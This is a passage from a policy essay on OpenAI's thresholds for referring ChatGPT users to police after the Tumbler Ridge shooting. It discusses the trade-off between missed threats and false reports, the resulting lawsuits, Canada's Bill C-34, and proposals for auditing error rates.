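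Less drastic responses avoid some of these harms. OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which somebody seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A mistaken pause is easy to undo, so the threshold for pausing an account can be much lower than the threshold for calling the police. But none of these measures alerts anyone who could stop an armed adult.

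### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI also said in the October announcement that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, its first widely reported figure for referrals. The company wrote that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As evidence it linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian case and one about cyberstalking in Florida.

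Two hundred referrals could include 190 real plots or ten. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not give the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter or the number of users from whom the referrals came. Without an earlier total, nobody can even tell how much the looser criteria increased reporting. To judge the threshold, outsiders would also need to know:

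- how many accounts the automated system flagged for violence, and how many of those OpenAI reviewed, banned and investigated in depth
- how many referrals the police found to be justified, and how many led them to question, search or detain somebody harmless
- how many users went on to attack someone after OpenAI had reviewed them and decided against a referral
- how many attackers used ChatGPT without setting off a flag at all

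OpenAI already publishes other counts regularly. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material between January and June 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for user data. Decisions about threats of violence are harder to score as right or wrong, because a reviewer has to predict what someone will do and not just recognise an illegal image, but counting flags, reviews and bans requires no prediction.

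OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to address how effective the safeguards are, but the company has not committed to publishing any particular figure.

### Changing a threshold after one known miss

O'Leary promised to keep strengthening the referral criteria "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy". A failure this serious calls for a review, but one miss gives very little information about where the threshold should be.

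In the worked example with two normal curves, the best threshold is 2.15, and the harmful inputs that the monitor misses at that threshold score about 1.3 on average. If one of these misses becomes a scandal and the operator lowers the threshold to 1.3 to catch similar inputs, the miss rate falls from 56% to 24%, but the false alarm rate rises from 1.6% to almost 10%. Total harm per million inputs increases from the equivalent of about 72,000 false alarms to about 121,000, which is worse than switching the monitor off. The school that raised its weapon scanner's sensitivity after a stabbing may have done something similar.

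Misses of this kind are also far more visible than the other outcomes. An attack makes the news and leads people to search the attacker's accounts. The public never hears about a harmless user whom the company rightly left alone, and a user it wrongly reported may never learn where the police got their information. An operator that adjusts the threshold whenever a mistake becomes public will mostly lower it.

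Whether the new criteria would have caught the Tumbler Ridge account is a weak test of them, because a rule that reported every banned user would also have caught it. A better test would be to apply the criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violence in, say, the first half of 2025, and count the referrals. A count of 30 would mean that the criteria picked out something about this case, while 30,000 would mean that they mainly lowered the threshold for reporting.

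The miss does justify dropping any rule that requires a user's chats to show the expected features, because one case is enough to prove that a dangerous user's chats can lack them. More cases are needed to show how often this happens. The loosened criteria could make OpenAI better at distinguishing dangerous users from others, as well as lower the threshold, if the behavioural experts recognise signs that the old checklist left out. Only error rates can show whether the criteria have done both or just lowered the threshold.

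### Who should decide

OpenAI currently decides which users to report to police. It has the conversations and can act within hours, so any workable arrangement will have its staff judge individual cases first. The company is less suited to setting the general threshold, because its interests affect whether it would rather miss a dangerous user or report a harmless one. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that lawsuits over the shooting allege executives put the company's image ahead of safety. Since the shooting, OpenAI has been under pressure to report more users, while harmless users who get reported have little influence. The article also quotes Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and argues that such cases expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

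On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California over the June decision. They want to recover public money spent on policing, health care and replacing the school, among other things. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Sharma counts the suit as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court.

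The complaint's first claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. It builds on the Tarasoff case, in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient and is professionally trained to judge them, a chatbot company sees text from a stranger. Another claim, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly, avoids part of this problem. kylaleelawyer (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real.

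Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Altman apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police. When Sharma wrote in September, OpenAI had not yet responded to the substance of any of the cases, but it has said it will do so in the appropriate forum, which it believes is British Columbia. The province's attorney general says the company refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

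A trial could establish facts that nobody outside the company can check now, including what the reviewers recommended. Courts are less suited to setting the threshold, because they would judge a missed case already knowing its outcome, without hearing from the thousands of harmless users who might have been reported under a looser rule. If companies can be sued for failing to report but rarely for reporting wrongly, they will report too much.

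The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked the federal government for Canada-wide standards that include "clear reporting thresholds". Ottawa introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a human who is available at that moment. A new independent regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*).

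Guidelines are weaker than the legal duty that some people wanted. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill relies on transparency rather than mandatory incident reporting. Companies would have to publish safety plans with risk assessments, statistics on flagged content and evidence of how well their measures work. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects instead to the combination of unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue. That concern is reasonable, because a company that faces a large fine for one kind of error and nothing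 for the other will set its threshold to avoid the fine, even if the guidelines are balanced.

None of this was law when the justice minister tabled a statement on 19 October about the bill's effects on constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights involved. DLA Piper expects it will be years before all the provisions apply, because most of the details depend on regulations that nobody has written yet.

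Independent experts could work faster, but the commission that Bill C-34 would create is better placed to decide how many harmless people the police should visit to prevent one attack. OpenAI already consults mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, but it selects them and they only advise. Psychologists can estimate how likely a certain kind of user is to attack somebody, but how many visits to accept is a value judgement, like the threshold for face searches. The commission would be independent of both the companies and the police, and would have to take privacy and free expression into account.

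### Writing down how many errors are acceptable

The proposals so far concern when companies should report and what they should publish. British Columbia's "clear reporting thresholds" could specify which signs require a report without anyone deciding how many mistakes to accept. O'Leary promised to reassess the automated system's thresholds periodically, but also didn't say what error rate would be too high.

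A regulator could require companies to write down how often they will tolerate each kind of error before the next attack puts pressure on them. To use illustrative numbers, a company might commit to reporting no more than five harmless people for each dangerous one. It might also commit to a limit on missed referrals, so that of the users it bans for violence but doesn't report to the police, no more than 1% should have been reported. Other people could dispute these limits, and a single terrible case would not be enough to show that the company had broken them.

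To check the first tolerance, the company needs the police to tell it what came of each referral. They could do this through the direct contact that OpenAI promised to set up with Canadian police, which could also carry the referrals themselves. To check the second, independent reviewers could reread a random sample of the cases that the company did not refer. If they read 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of mistakes was below 1%. The reviewers should not know how each case turned out, or they will read warning signs into the ones that ended badly.

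Such an audit would miss dangerous users whom the automated system never flagged. After a serious attack, investigators could check whether the attacker had used a chatbot and which thresholds the account had crossed, as the inquiry into the lost Tornado traced each condition that the aircraft had met. The company could publish the resulting error rates but keep the signs its reviewers look for private, because people could use them to avoid detection.

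If a conversation worries an experienced reviewer but matches none of the written criteria, the reviewer should still be allowed to send it to the in-depth investigation, and should record why. The company could then count those cases separately and see whether concern was justified more often in them than in cases that matched the criteria. It should also record every time a manager overrules a recommendation to call the police, and the manager's reasons.
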